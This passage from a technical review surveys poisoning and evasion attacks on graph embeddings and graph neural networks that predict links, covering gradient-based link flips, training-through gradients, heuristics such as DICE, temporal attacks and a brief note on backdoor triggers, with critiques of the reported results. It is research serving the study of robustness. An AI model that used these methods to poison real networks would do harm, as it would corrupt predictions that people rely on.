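The attack then converts the eigenvalues into an estimated loss. It passes them through the filter, drops the K strongest patterns and multiplies the rest by vol/(bT) and by one over the smallest degree. It ignores the logarithm, because nobody knows how to follow a spectrum through one. For an embedding with one dimension, a window of two and b = 1, the results are:

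| Flip | Eigenvalues by the formula | True eigenvalues | Loss from the formula | Loss from the true eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | – | 2.37 |
| Delete 2–3 | 1, 0.75, −0.75, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| Add 1–3 | 1, −0.04, −0.33, −0.63 | 1, 0.23, −0.50, −0.73 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Deleting the middle link raises the loss and adding a shortcut lowers it, so the formula ranks the two flips correctly. But the example also exposes a weakness in the goal, which is that raising this loss doesn't necessarily damage predictions about the original links. The loss compares the new embedding with the poisoned network, so it measures how hard the poisoned network is to compress. A false link between 1 and 3 makes that network easier to compress, so it scores badly as an attack even though it adds false information to the training data.

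### Greedy flips and chosen pairs

The general attack scores each candidate flip separately and makes the f flips with the highest scores. Every existing link is a candidate for deletion except one random link per node, which stays so that no node becomes isolated. There are too many missing links to score them all, so the attack samples 20,000, about half a percent of those in Cora. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried recomputing the eigenvalues after every few flips, but found no benefit.

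They compared the scores for 20,000 random flips in Cora with the true loss, including the logarithm. With 32 dimensions, the correlation was 0.90, compared with only 0.11 for a version that relied on the gradient. They attribute the gradient's limited usefulness to the fact that it measures the effect of a tiny change in a link, not a whole flip. The sensitivity formula for CNE has the same problem.

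A separate method attacks link prediction for chosen pairs of nodes. In the test on Cora, the targets were 10% of the links and three times as many unlinked pairs, none of which the attacker could flip. For every candidate flip, the method estimates the new eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues, builds an approximate embedding from them and computes average precision on the target pairs. It then makes the flips that give the lowest values. After roughly 1,000 flips, or about 12.5% of the links, and retraining with ordinary DeepWalk, performance on the targets had fallen by almost 10%. Deleting links did more harm than adding them.

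That is a small effect for a large budget, even though the attacker fully knew the network, the model and the test pairs. The study's most impressive results are for node labelling. On the political blogs network, adding links equal to 6% of the total lowered labelling accuracy by more than 23%.

Two other findings also come from labelling rather than link prediction. The attack still worked, though less well, when half the nodes were off limits. It also transferred, meaning it harmed models other than the one under attack. Deleting 500 of Cora's links lowered the labelling score by 3.5% for node2vec, 9.0% for label propagation (which spreads known labels along links) and 2.3% for a graph neural network. The last figure is shaky, because half as many deletions lowered the same network's score by 3.3%, and a simple rule based on centrality lowered it by 6.3%.

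### Gradients through the factorisation

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, started from the same matrix but used the gradient of particular node pairs' scores with respect to the links.

They let each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1, so that a link can be partly present. Let Z be the matrix that DeepWalk or LINE factorises, X_i the vector of node i and Y_j a second vector that skip-gram learns for node j's appearances near others. At the optimum, the errors in fitting row i must balance:

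$$\sum_j (Z_{ij} - X_i Y_j^T)\,Y_j = 0 \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}} = \Big(\sum_{j'} Y_{j'} Y_{j'}^T\Big)^{-1} Y_j .$$

When an entry of Z changes, X_i moves just enough to restore the balance, as in the analysis of CNE. The derivation holds the second vectors fixed, much as the shortcut for CNE holds the other nodes fixed. It also treats the degrees as constant, although every flip changes two of them.

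The chain rule then gives the effect of every link on the attacker's goal. Missing links start at a small value such as 0.001, because an exact zero would have no gradient. After many small steps, the attacker rounds the values to whole links. An attacker who may add 100 links, for example, picks the 100 missing ones with values closest to 1. Sun and colleagues considered rounding at intervals, which would lose less, but rounded once at the end because it was easier.

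They tested the attack on Cora, on Citeseer (another citation network) and on a Facebook network with 4,039 people and 88,234 friendships. In one set of experiments, they tried to raise or lower the score of a single pair, and averaged the results over 32 target pairs for each setting. They ran both direct attacks, on links that touch a target, and indirect ones, on links elsewhere.

To raise a pair's score by adding links directly, the attack mostly connected each target to the other's neighbours. In the indirect version, it connected one target's neighbours to the other's neighbours. Both patterns make sense for a model based on random walks, because a walker starting from one target then reaches the other more often. The patterns are also easy to guess, and a rule that connected the targets to the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank did about as well as the optimised attack. Personalised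 PageRank measures how often a walker who keeps returning to the targets visits each node.

Lowering a score by adding links was even easier on Cora. Adding random links from the targets worked almost as well as the optimised attack against DeepWalk, and in some cases lowered the similarity by about 0.8, where the maximum similarity is 1. A paper with three or four citations has few links to determine its vector, so a handful of arbitrary new ones can change it greatly. On Facebook, where people have more than 40 friends on average, random links did worse once the attacker could add many. Optimisation helped more in the indirect attacks, where it beat random flips at both raising and lowering scores.

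### When the attacker knows the test

In the second set of experiments, Sun and colleagues tried to lower average precision over a whole test set. Half of the test pairs were links they had removed before training, and half were pairs of unlinked nodes.

| Network and model | No attack | 300 random additions | 300 optimised additions | 300 optimised deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
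| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

In this version of Cora, 300 links are about 6% of the total. Adding just 25 links, about 0.5%, lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.917 to 0.832. These losses are by far the largest in the early research on link prediction.

The attacker's knowledge of the test pairs explains much of this damage. With equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.5. DeepWalk scored 0.433 on Citeseer, so the attack had partly reversed the ranking. Its objective was defined on the test pairs themselves, so it could push the linked ones apart and pull the unlinked ones together. The scores measure the damage to a few thousand pairs the attacker knew, and predictions for the millions of other pairs may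 have suffered much less.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, adding links did more harm than deleting them, the opposite of what Bojchevski and Günnemann found. The attacks' search methods could explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' gradient covers every missing link. If Bojchevski and Günnemann sampled additions as sparsely for their attack on chosen pairs as for their general attack, they would have missed most of the best ones. The two studies also used different versions of Cora and different mixes of test pairs, so we can't tell from these experiments whether adding or deleting links is worse in general.

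Sun and colleagues' case study on co-authors connects these attacks to the karate club and political books networks. Their network had 500 prolific authors from machine learning and data mining and 500 from computer security, and only 1,014 of its 28,274 links joined authors from different fields. When the attack on overall accuracy added links, 39 of its first 40 were between fields. Random choice would have given around 21, since about 53% of all missing links are between fields. This agrees with the tests on CNE, where false links between communities were among the most disruptive flips, even though the case study used a different model and measured the effect on accuracy.

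In the same network, an indirect attack deleted links to reduce the similarity between two Stanford professors, one from each field. Their similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.37. The first two links deleted were on the shortest path between the professors.

### What later tests changed

Later researchers compared the 2019 general attack with newer ones, and it did poorly on link prediction. Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, gave each attack 1,000 flips on Cora, the same 12.5% as before. Their own attack uses the papers' topics to find flips that blur the groups. For link prediction, they report average precision after deletions only:

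| Model | No attack | Random deletions | 2019 general attack | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorisation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DeepWalk, by skip-gram | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| node2vec | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Most of the damage comes from losing an eighth of the links, regardless of which ones. Choosing the links carefully adds a point or two of damage at most, and the 2019 attack harmed two of the models less than random deletion did. VIKING did more damage on Citeseer, where it lowered skip-gram DeepWalk's score from 0.95 to 0.81. Some poisoned networks gave better predictions than the originals. On the political blogs, for example, random deletions raised node2vec's average precision from 0.37 to 0.41.

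Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation*, found much the same. Under the 2019 attack, DeepWalk's AUC for link prediction on Cora was 0.885 with 1% of links flipped and 0.881 with 10%, while labelling accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The attack harms the embedding, but largely in ways that don't affect link prediction. That fits the weakness in the attack's goal, since a network that is harder to compress can still have its links in roughly the right places.

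Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack for contrastive learning, which trains a graph neural network to give a node similar vectors in two randomly altered copies of the network. The attack flips one link, retrains the model and recomputes the gradient before choosing the next. This is slow, but each choice takes account of the earlier ones. When transferred to DeepWalk, its flips lowered AUC to 0.839 at a 10% budget. Metattack, an attack designed for node labelling, lowered it to 0.832. Both lowered AUC more than the attack derived from DeepWalk itself.

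Neither comparison includes Sun and colleagues' attack, so the large losses reported in 2018 still stand for an attacker who knows the test pairs. But the case for a general vulnerability is now weaker, because flipping a tenth of the links without that knowledge lowers DeepWalk's score by only a few points.

Other results on transfer are harder to apply. *IGA-LWP* reports that changes to link weights, chosen to attack a graph auto-encoder, also worsened DeepWalk's and node2vec's predictions of weights. *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (2024) found node2vec more robust than DeepWalk to both random and targeted changes. It attributes this partly to DeepWalk's tendency to encode node degree in its embeddings, which makes them vulnerable to noise in the degrees. The study measured only how well the embeddings recover communities.

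### Links with a sign

*Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, November 2026), the most recent analysis, covers networks in which a link can be positive or negative, such as trust and distrust between traders. It considers the effects of adding a link, deleting one and reversing its sign. It builds on *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which examines how far an embedding moves on average over many possible node attributes and searches for the flips that move it most.

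Their models have no random walks. The simpler one computes a node's vector by adding up the attributes of its positive neighbours and subtracting those of its negative ones. Let δ_uv be the change in the entry for nodes u and v, and let K_vw measure how strongly the attributes of v and w go together. The expected squared movement of the embedding is

$$\sum_{\{u,v\}} \delta_{uv}^2 (K_{uu} + K_{vv}) \; + \; 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} \delta_{uv}\,\delta_{uv'}\,K_{vv'} ,$$

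where the second sum covers pairs of changes that share a node u. Adding or deleting a link changes the entry by 1, and reversing a sign changes it by 2, so a reversal counts four times as much.

The second sum gives the exact effect of combining flips, which the single-flip tests on CNE did not settle. Suppose K is 1 for every node with itself and 0.5 for two particular nodes. Adding a positive link from u to each of them gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Adding a positive link to one and deleting a positive link to the other gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Changes in the same direction reinforce each other when the neighbours are alike. The result is exact because the model is simple and has no training that would respond to the change.

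Zhang and Zhang chose flips to maximise this movement, with a budget of 5% of the links. They used a second model, the signed Laplacian, which works with the differences between a node's attributes and its neighbours'. The table gives the movement of the embedding relative to its original size and the average drop in AUC when predicting signed links.

| Network | Model | Movement | AUC drop, chosen flips | AUC drop, random flips |
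|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 50 nodes | Adjacency | 0.36 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Synthetic, 50 nodes | Laplacian | 1.40 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| Highland tribes | Adjacency | 0.33 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| Highland tribes | Laplacian | 0.52 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| Bitcoin | Adjacency | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Bitcoin | Laplacian | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

The chosen flips did more harm than random ones in every case, but the losses were small. On the synthetic and tribal networks, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average drop. In the synthetic network, the attack on the adjacency model mostly reversed the signs of links between the two communities. The chosen flips tended to make links within a community positive and links between communities negative, which deepened the divide. By contrast, the links that Sun and colleagues added joined the fields together.

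The predictor in these tests was trained on clean links and then frozen, so the tests measure evasion, not poisoning. Retraining could reduce or increase the damage.

Even so, the table shows embedding movement and accuracy side by side, which Chen and colleagues' tests of CNE don't. On Bitcoin, the adjacency embedding moved by 30% of its size, but AUC fell by only about one point.

The studies of attacks on DeepWalk and LINE do measure accuracy, but after far more flips. Except at Sun and colleagues' smallest budgets, the reported losses come from changing several percent of the links, whereas one flip in Cora changes about 0.02%. None of these studies reports the accuracy lost to a single flip. On the karate club, it would be a small job to retrain DeepWalk after each of the 561 possible flips and test it on hidden links. This would show whether the flips that change the predictions most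 also make them less accurate.

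## Attacks on graph neural networks that predict links

To attack DeepWalk, researchers first had to replace its random walks with a matrix they could differentiate. A graph neural network computes its predictions from the links with ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker can skip this step and calculate directly how each link affects each prediction.

Many researchers test these attacks on a fixed model, a setting called evasion. The same attack may do much less harm once the owner retrains the model.

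### How a false link reaches other nodes

In the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, every node starts with a list of features, such as the words in a scientific paper. Each layer then mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big) .$$

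H⁽⁰⁾ holds the original features. Ã is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from each node to itself, and D̃ holds the resulting degrees, which scale the sum over neighbours to roughly an average. W holds learned weights, which are the same for every node, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer passes features one link further.

Suppose papers A, B and C are about robots and paper D is about birds. A has a link to B, B has a link to C, and D has no links. We can write the robot papers' features as (1, 0) and the bird paper's as (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each layer take a plain average and leave out W and σ. In the true network, all four papers then keep their original features through both layers. If an attacker adds a false link between C and D, the features change as follows:

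| Paper | Features | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.89, 0.11) |
| C | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.72, 0.28) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.58, 0.42) |

B and D are now two steps apart, and the second layer brings some of D's bird features to B through C. The dot product of B and D rises from 0 to 0.56. The dot product of A and B falls from 1 to 0.89, although the attacker changed neither A nor B directly. Under Kipf and Welling's exact rule, A's embedding changes too, because the weight of a link depends on the degrees of the nodes at both ends.

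In the example, D makes up a third of C's first average. If C already had links to 20 robot papers, D's share would fall to 1/22.

The same two researchers built a link predictor from these layers. The graph auto-encoder of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, uses two layers to compute a vector z for each node. The probability of a link between nodes i and j is 1/(1 + exp(−z_i·z_j)), so a dot product of 0 gives 50% and a dot product of 2 gives 88%. The variational form computes a mean and a spread for each node and draws z at random from the bell curve they describe. Its training maximises

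$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(A \mid Z)\big] - KL\big(q(Z \mid X, A)\,\|\,p(Z)\big) .$$

The first term rewards vectors Z that reproduce the links. The second keeps q, the distribution of the vectors given the features X and the links, close to a standard normal distribution p.

In poisoning, a false link affects this model twice. It changes the encoder's averages, and the training loss counts it as a right answer.

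### Ranking flips with a fixed model

*Link Prediction Adversarial Attack Via Iterative Gradient Attack* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the iterative gradient attack, which first appeared in 2018 and comes from a different team than the one that tested CNE. The attacker trains a graph auto-encoder on the clean network and picks a target pair. The attacker then holds the learned weights fixed and computes the derivative of the target's prediction error with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.

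The attacker should add a missing link if its entry has a positive derivative, because raising the entry would increase the error, and delete an existing link if the derivative is negative. The attacker makes the flips whose derivatives are largest in magnitude, recomputes the derivatives on the altered network and repeats until the budget runs out.

Chen, Lin and colleagues found that a few flips fooled the auto-encoder and that most other link predictors they tried were vulnerable too. They also proposed using the attack to protect private relationships from link prediction.

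As a poisoning method, however, it is incomplete, because the derivative captures the change in the averages but not the change in the weights when the owner retrains the model. Heo and colleagues found the opposite gap in earlier influence estimates, which accounted for changes in the weights but left out the paths between nodes.

### Taking the gradient through training

Li and colleagues attacked the variational auto-encoder with a gradient that covers both effects. They adapted the idea from Zügner and Günnemann's attack on node labelling. Training changes the weights θ in many small steps, and each step depends on the network:

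$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(\theta_t, A)}{\partial \theta} .$$

Here L is the training loss and α is the size of a step. Since every step is a formula, we can differentiate it with respect to the links and carry the result forward to the next step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial A} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}\right) .$$

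If L̃ is the error on the target, its full derivative after t steps is

$$\frac{d\tilde L}{dA} = \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \tilde L}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA} .$$

The iterative gradient attack uses only the first term on the right.

A model with a single weight θ shows what the second term adds. Suppose its prediction for the target is θ, and each training step moves θ halfway towards a, the value of some link. Starting from 0, θ is 0.5a after one step and 0.75a after two. Changing a after training has no effect on the prediction, so the fixed-model gradient is zero and an attacker relying on it would dismiss this link, even though the gradient through the two training steps is 0.75.

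Li and colleagues add up the target's error over all rounds of training and differentiate the total once. They then make the flips with the largest derivatives. This is faster than recomputing the derivatives after every flip, but it can't account for how flips combine.

The attacker sees all links, features and node labels. The attacker also knows that the victim is a variational auto-encoder or a similar model, but doesn't know its exact design, and so trains a substitute. In the experiments, the victim and the substitute were both variational auto-encoders, so the attacker had chosen the right type of model.

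Li and colleagues retrained the victim model from scratch on the altered network, so these are poisoning results. For each setting, they made 20 attempts to change the prediction for a single pair. The table gives the success rates on three citation networks with a budget of 5% of all links. The older attacks include PGD, another gradient method, and DICE, a simple rule that deletes links inside groups and adds links between them.

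| Attack | Hide a link: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Create a link: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 30% | 35% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| PGD | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| DICE | 35% | 35% | 40% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Zügner and Günnemann's attack | 45% | 45% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
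| Li and colleagues' attack | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Creating a false link was easier than hiding a real one for every attack. One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the tables and the conclusion support this ordering. The new attack's lead in creating links is probably real. On Cora it succeeded 20 times and the runner-up 14 times. Two equally good attacks would differ by that much about 2% of the time, and the gaps on the other two networks are similar. The new attack's lead in hiding links is only one or two successes out of 20, which could easily be luck. Random rewiring succeeded two to four times, and some of those successes may be due to the randomness of retraining.

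The iterative gradient attack was the least effective of the deliberate attacks. DICE, which needs no model, matched or beat it on every network at every budget. This fits the objection that a gradient from a fixed model misses the effect of retraining. However, 20 attempts per setting are too few to be sure about differences of 5 or 10 points.

The budget is also very large for a single prediction. In Cora, 5% of the links is 271 flips and 1% is 54, while two average papers have about eight links in total. On Pubmed, 5% is more than 2,200 flips. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% gave the new attack at most two more successes out of 20. Most of the successes evidently needed no more than the first 1%, so a test with one to ten flips would better measure how fragile the model is.

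The 100% result may also depend on the attacker flipping the target pair itself. The published algorithm has no step that prevents this, whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann ruled it out in their experiments. Adding the target link to the training data is the most obvious way to make a model predict it. If that happened here, the result is little evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker leaves the target pair alone.

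Li and colleagues also tried to lower accuracy over a whole set of pairs, such as the test set. Their attack reduced AUC and average precision slightly more than older attacks, and here a larger budget made a clear difference. Like Sun and colleagues' attack on DeepWalk, it targeted pairs the attacker already knew.

### Whether anyone would notice

To check that their changes were unnoticeable, Li and colleagues drew Cora before and after the attack and compared some of its statistics:

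| | Original | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 4,488 | 4,656 | 4,986 | 5,358 |
| Diameter | 21 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Average path length | 6.79 | 6.42 | 5.80 | 5.00 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The diameter is the greatest number of steps between two connected nodes. It fell from 21 to 18 with a 10% budget and to 14 with a 20% budget, because false links created shortcuts. It didn't change with a 5% budget, but this is weak evidence that the attack is hidden. The diameter depends on a few very remote nodes, so an attacker can add hundreds of links elsewhere without affecting it. The average path length, which depends on all the nodes, had already fallen by 5% at that budget.

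The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other, gives better evidence that the false links are hard to spot. Adding random links to a sparse network usually lowers the coefficient, but in this test it rose. Many of the false links therefore probably joined papers that already shared a neighbour, and such a link looks natural when inspected alone.

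All of these comparisons require a clean copy of the network. An owner who has only the poisoned version can't tell whether a diameter of 18 is suspicious.

### Judging a pair from its surroundings

SEAL, which put wrong answers at the top of its list in the protein comparison, works differently from an auto-encoder. To predict whether two nodes are linked, it extracts the part of the network within a step or two of either node. It labels each node in that part by its position relative to the pair, and a graph neural network then classifies the whole part as "link" or "no link".

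In theory, a small piece of the network around a pair of nodes should be enough to predict whether they are linked. Several well-known similarity scores that use the whole network, including PageRank, can be approximated from this piece, with an error that shrinks at least exponentially as the piece grows.

Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, trained SEAL on clean data and kept it fixed, so theirs is an evasion attack. The attacker knows the network and the model completely, but may not flip the target pair. The budget is the sum of the two target nodes' degrees, enough to delete every link they have. Each flip must also keep the network's degree distribution nearly unchanged, as judged by a statistical test.

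A flip also changes SEAL's position labels, so the usual gradient methods don't apply. Lin and colleagues instead try each allowed flip, keep the one that pushes the prediction furthest towards the wrong answer, extract the surrounding subgraph again and repeat. A faster version considers only flips that change which nodes are close to both targets. To hide a link, it deletes links among these nodes, and to create one, it adds links that bring more nodes close to both targets.

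They attacked 20 random pairs per network that SEAL had classified correctly, half of them linked, and averaged five runs.

| Network | Full search | Full search, attacker controls a quarter of the nodes | Faster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir (airports) | 96% | 66% | 98% |
| NS (network scientists) | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| C. elegans (a worm's neurons) | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 83% | 70% | 78% |

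In one case on the network of scientists, a single added link changed the prediction from "no link" to "link". Under the full search, the AUC for the 20 pairs fell to between 0 and 0.21. This figure covers only pairs that the attacker targeted one at a time, so it doesn't mean that SEAL's other predictions failed.

Well-connected pairs were much harder to attack. On USAir, with a quarter of the nodes under the attacker's control, the success rate was 91% for pairs with fewer than 30 links between them, 65% for pairs with 31 to 90, and 44% above that. The budget grows with the number of links, so the attacker succeeded less often on well-connected pairs despite having more flips. Dilution, as in the example with the robot papers, would explain this.

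The altered networks also degraded simple scores that involve no training. On USAir, the AUC of counting common neighbours fell from 0.93 to 0.14. The AUC of multiplying the two nodes' degrees fell only from 0.84 to 0.83, since that score ignores who the neighbours are. Evasion and poisoning are the same for simple scores because they have no learned weights to refit. The study leaves open whether retraining SEAL, which has learned weights, on the altered network would improve its predictions or worsen them further.

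### When the target is the strength of a link

*IGA-LWP* adapts the iterative gradient attack to target predictions of link weights, such as the number of messages between two students. The attacker may change only the weights of existing links.

Changing only the weights of links avoids one of the main difficulties of attacking networks. A weight can change by a small amount, so the derivative describes a change that the attacker can make. Some checks also become useless, because the attack neither adds nor removes links, and the degrees, the diameter and the clustering coefficient stay the same unless the owner computes them from the weights.

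There is no clear line between success and failure either, so *IGA-LWP* measures how well the predicted weights correlate with the true ones. The table gives the correlation for attacks where the number of changed weights was half the number of links the two target nodes have. "Nearby" means the attacker could change only links that touch the target.

| Network | No attack | Random changes, anywhere | Chosen changes, anywhere | Chosen changes, nearby |
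|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worm's neurons | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| A worm's metabolism | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| Co-authors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Student messages | 0.52 | 0.49 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

On three of the four networks, the chosen changes destroyed or reversed the correlation. The main victim, an auto-encoder called SEA, was trained beforehand and held fixed, so these attacks are evasion. Each run had only ten target links, which makes the correlation noisy, although averaging over ten runs helps. The tests on DeepWalk and node2vec are closer to poisoning, because those models need retraining.

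The changes may also be less subtle than they appear. *IGA-LWP* converts each weight w to exp(−1/w), which puts all weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 72 becomes 0.986. Raising this by 0.01 is equivalent to raising the original weight from 72 to about 263, which anyone who checked the original records might notice.

### Networks that change over time

Several recent attacks concern networks whose links have dates, such as messages or edits to Wikipedia. A temporal graph neural network learns from past interactions and predicts who will interact next. Researchers often score it by mean reciprocal rank, in which a prediction scores 1/3 if the model ranks the true partner third among the candidates.

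*LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) poisons four graph neural networks that predict links. The attacker knows nothing about the model and can see and change only the training period, the first 70% of the data. The attacker first deletes the links that rank highest on a measure of importance, such as the degree of their nodes, then adds false links at plausible times between nodes active at those times, and tries to keep each node's degree unchanged. The attack needs no gradients or substitute model.

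Training on the altered data lowered the models' scores by an average of 29%, with drops ranging from 16% on Enron's emails to 42% on an online course platform. The attack beat most of the 11 competing methods in most settings. But on Wikipedia, rules that only deleted links did about as much damage or slightly more, so the false links added little there.

These results are better evidence of poisoning than most, because the attacker never saw the test links. But the attacker could change up to 30% of the links, and losing that much training data to ordinary errors would probably also worsen predictions.

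Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, poisoned the same four models. They concentrated on nodes that were quickly gaining links or that lay on many shortest paths between others. Around those nodes, they deleted real links that a substitute model scored as likely and added false links that it scored as unlikely. The largest drop in mean reciprocal rank over five datasets was 36%, which isn't comparable with the 29% average for *LoReTTA*. The four models date from 2018 to 2020, so neither attack has been tested on newer temporal models.

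Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, attacked a fixed model with a program that learned by trial and error which links to change. The program could query the model about 4,000 to 5,000 times per attack. After each query, it received a score for how well the model's predictions matched the real future links, which an outside attacker would rarely know.

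In Li, Pang and Wang's comparison, an earlier learned attack did less damage than random flips in six of nine tests. In one run they examined, it had ended up repeatedly adding a link from one node to itself. Their own attack, also learned, beat random flips in all nine tests, sometimes narrowly. On the Facebook network, it lowered one model's score from 0.975 to 0.965, while random flips lowered it to 0.968.

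In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the input at prediction time. In *A backdoor attack against link prediction tasks with graph neural networks* (Dai and Sun, 2024), the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in the training data, and the model then outputs the attacker's chosen prediction whenever the trigger appears. The model works normally without the trigger, so a good AUC on clean data doesn't rule out a backdoor.

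### Citation networks, features and weak comparisons

The attack through training has only been tested on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, which are citation networks whose papers have between three and five links on average. Both the averaging example and the SEAL results suggest that such sparsely connected nodes are the easiest to attack, so a dense social network might be harder to attack.

It is also hard to add or delete references in a paper that has already been published. A real attacker would more likely publish new papers with misleading references, which adds nodes as well as links, and none of these attacks on citation networks does that.

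Citation networks have informative features, which should help the defender. On clean data, Kipf and Welling found that adding the papers' words as features raised the graph auto-encoder's AUC from 0.84 to 0.91 on Cora and from 0.82 to 0.96 on Pubmed. An attacker who changes only the links leaves these words intact. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that in node labelling, a model that uses features alone is immune to link flips.

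Link prediction can't be made immune in the same way, because even a model that uses only the words has to learn from examples of linked and unlinked papers, which the attacker can falsify. Li and colleagues created false links in 90% to 100% of attempts, although the attacked model had the true features. They didn't repeat the attack on a model without features, so we don't know how much the features protected the model. Running the same flips against the auto-encoder with and without features would measure this.

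The comparisons are often too weak to show how much a sophisticated attack gains. Lin and colleagues compared their two searches only with each other, so we can't tell how often random flips near the target would have fooled SEAL. *IGA-LWP* was tested against random changes and a rule based on common neighbours, but the rule did hardly better than chance when it could change weights anywhere. A fairer comparison would use the obvious strategy for each goal, such as giving two nodes more common neighbours to create a link between them.

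## Simple rules for choosing links, compared

An optimised attack has to differentiate or retrain a model, sometimes thousands of times. A simple rule, such as deleting the links between the best-connected nodes, needs only the network. If such rules do nearly as much damage, attackers have little reason to optimise.

The rule that researchers most often use as a baseline is DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Marcin Waniek and three co-authors published it in 2018 as a way to hide a group of people from community detection. In the widest comparison of simple rules, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, tested DICE and 13 others:

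| Basis of the rule | Links to delete | Links to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Any | Between any two unlinked nodes |
| High degree (two versions) | Those whose two nodes have the largest total degree, or the largest product of degrees | To a node drawn in proportion to its degree, from a node drawn evenly or by degree |
| Difference in degree (two versions) | Between nodes of similar degree, or of very different degree | The same two choices |
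| Groups | Inside a group | Between groups |
| Combinations | Random rewiring deletes a link and reconnects one of its ends elsewhere | DICE tosses a coin to delete inside a group or add between groups |

### Ten embeddings under attack

Mara and colleagues applied these rules to ten embedding methods with 128 dimensions each. DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE and VERSE are related to skip-gram. GraRep, HOPE, NetMF and M-NMF factorise a matrix, and SDNE and PRUNE are neural networks. The researchers did not include CNE, although two of them helped to develop it.

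Random additions and deletions had budgets from 10% to 90% of the links, and the comparison of all 14 rules used a budget of 20%. This comparison favours random rewiring, because each rewired link counts once against the budget but involves two flips.

Node classification, or labelling nodes, became clearly less accurate. On the Citeseer citation network, accuracy fell steadily as links were removed and collapsed when 90% were gone. Adding links did more harm than deleting them at budgets below 20%, but less at larger budgets. Network reconstruction, the task closest to link prediction, was much less affected. On a Facebook network, most methods kept an AUC close to 1 over a wide range of random changes.

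Predictions about links appeared sturdier than predictions about nodes, but Mara and colleagues tested the two tasks on different networks. They classified nodes in Citeseer and Cora, where papers have about four links each, and reconstructed Facebook and Polblogs, where nodes have 44 and 27 links respectively. Nodes with few links are generally easier to move, so the difference may come from the networks rather than the tasks.

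The choice of rule mattered little. Mara and colleagues write in their abstract that rules based on degree and group labels did the most damage on average, but in their conclusion they report no significant differences between the deliberate rules. In attacks on node classification, even knowing all the labels gave the attacker no significant advantage.

Allowing deletions to disconnect the network lowered the average classification score more than choosing links by degree instead of at random. When deletions could not disconnect the network, the score was 0.651 with random deletions and 0.637 with deletions by degree. Without this restriction, the scores were 0.612 and 0.606.

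### Reconstruction is easier than link prediction

Tests of link prediction normally use links hidden from the model. Mara and colleagues instead trained each embedding on the poisoned network, along with a classifier that learned to tell that network's linked pairs from its unlinked ones. They then tested the classifier on a 5% sample of all pairs, scoring its predictions against the original network. The model had therefore already seen every original link in the sample during training, except those the attacker had deleted.

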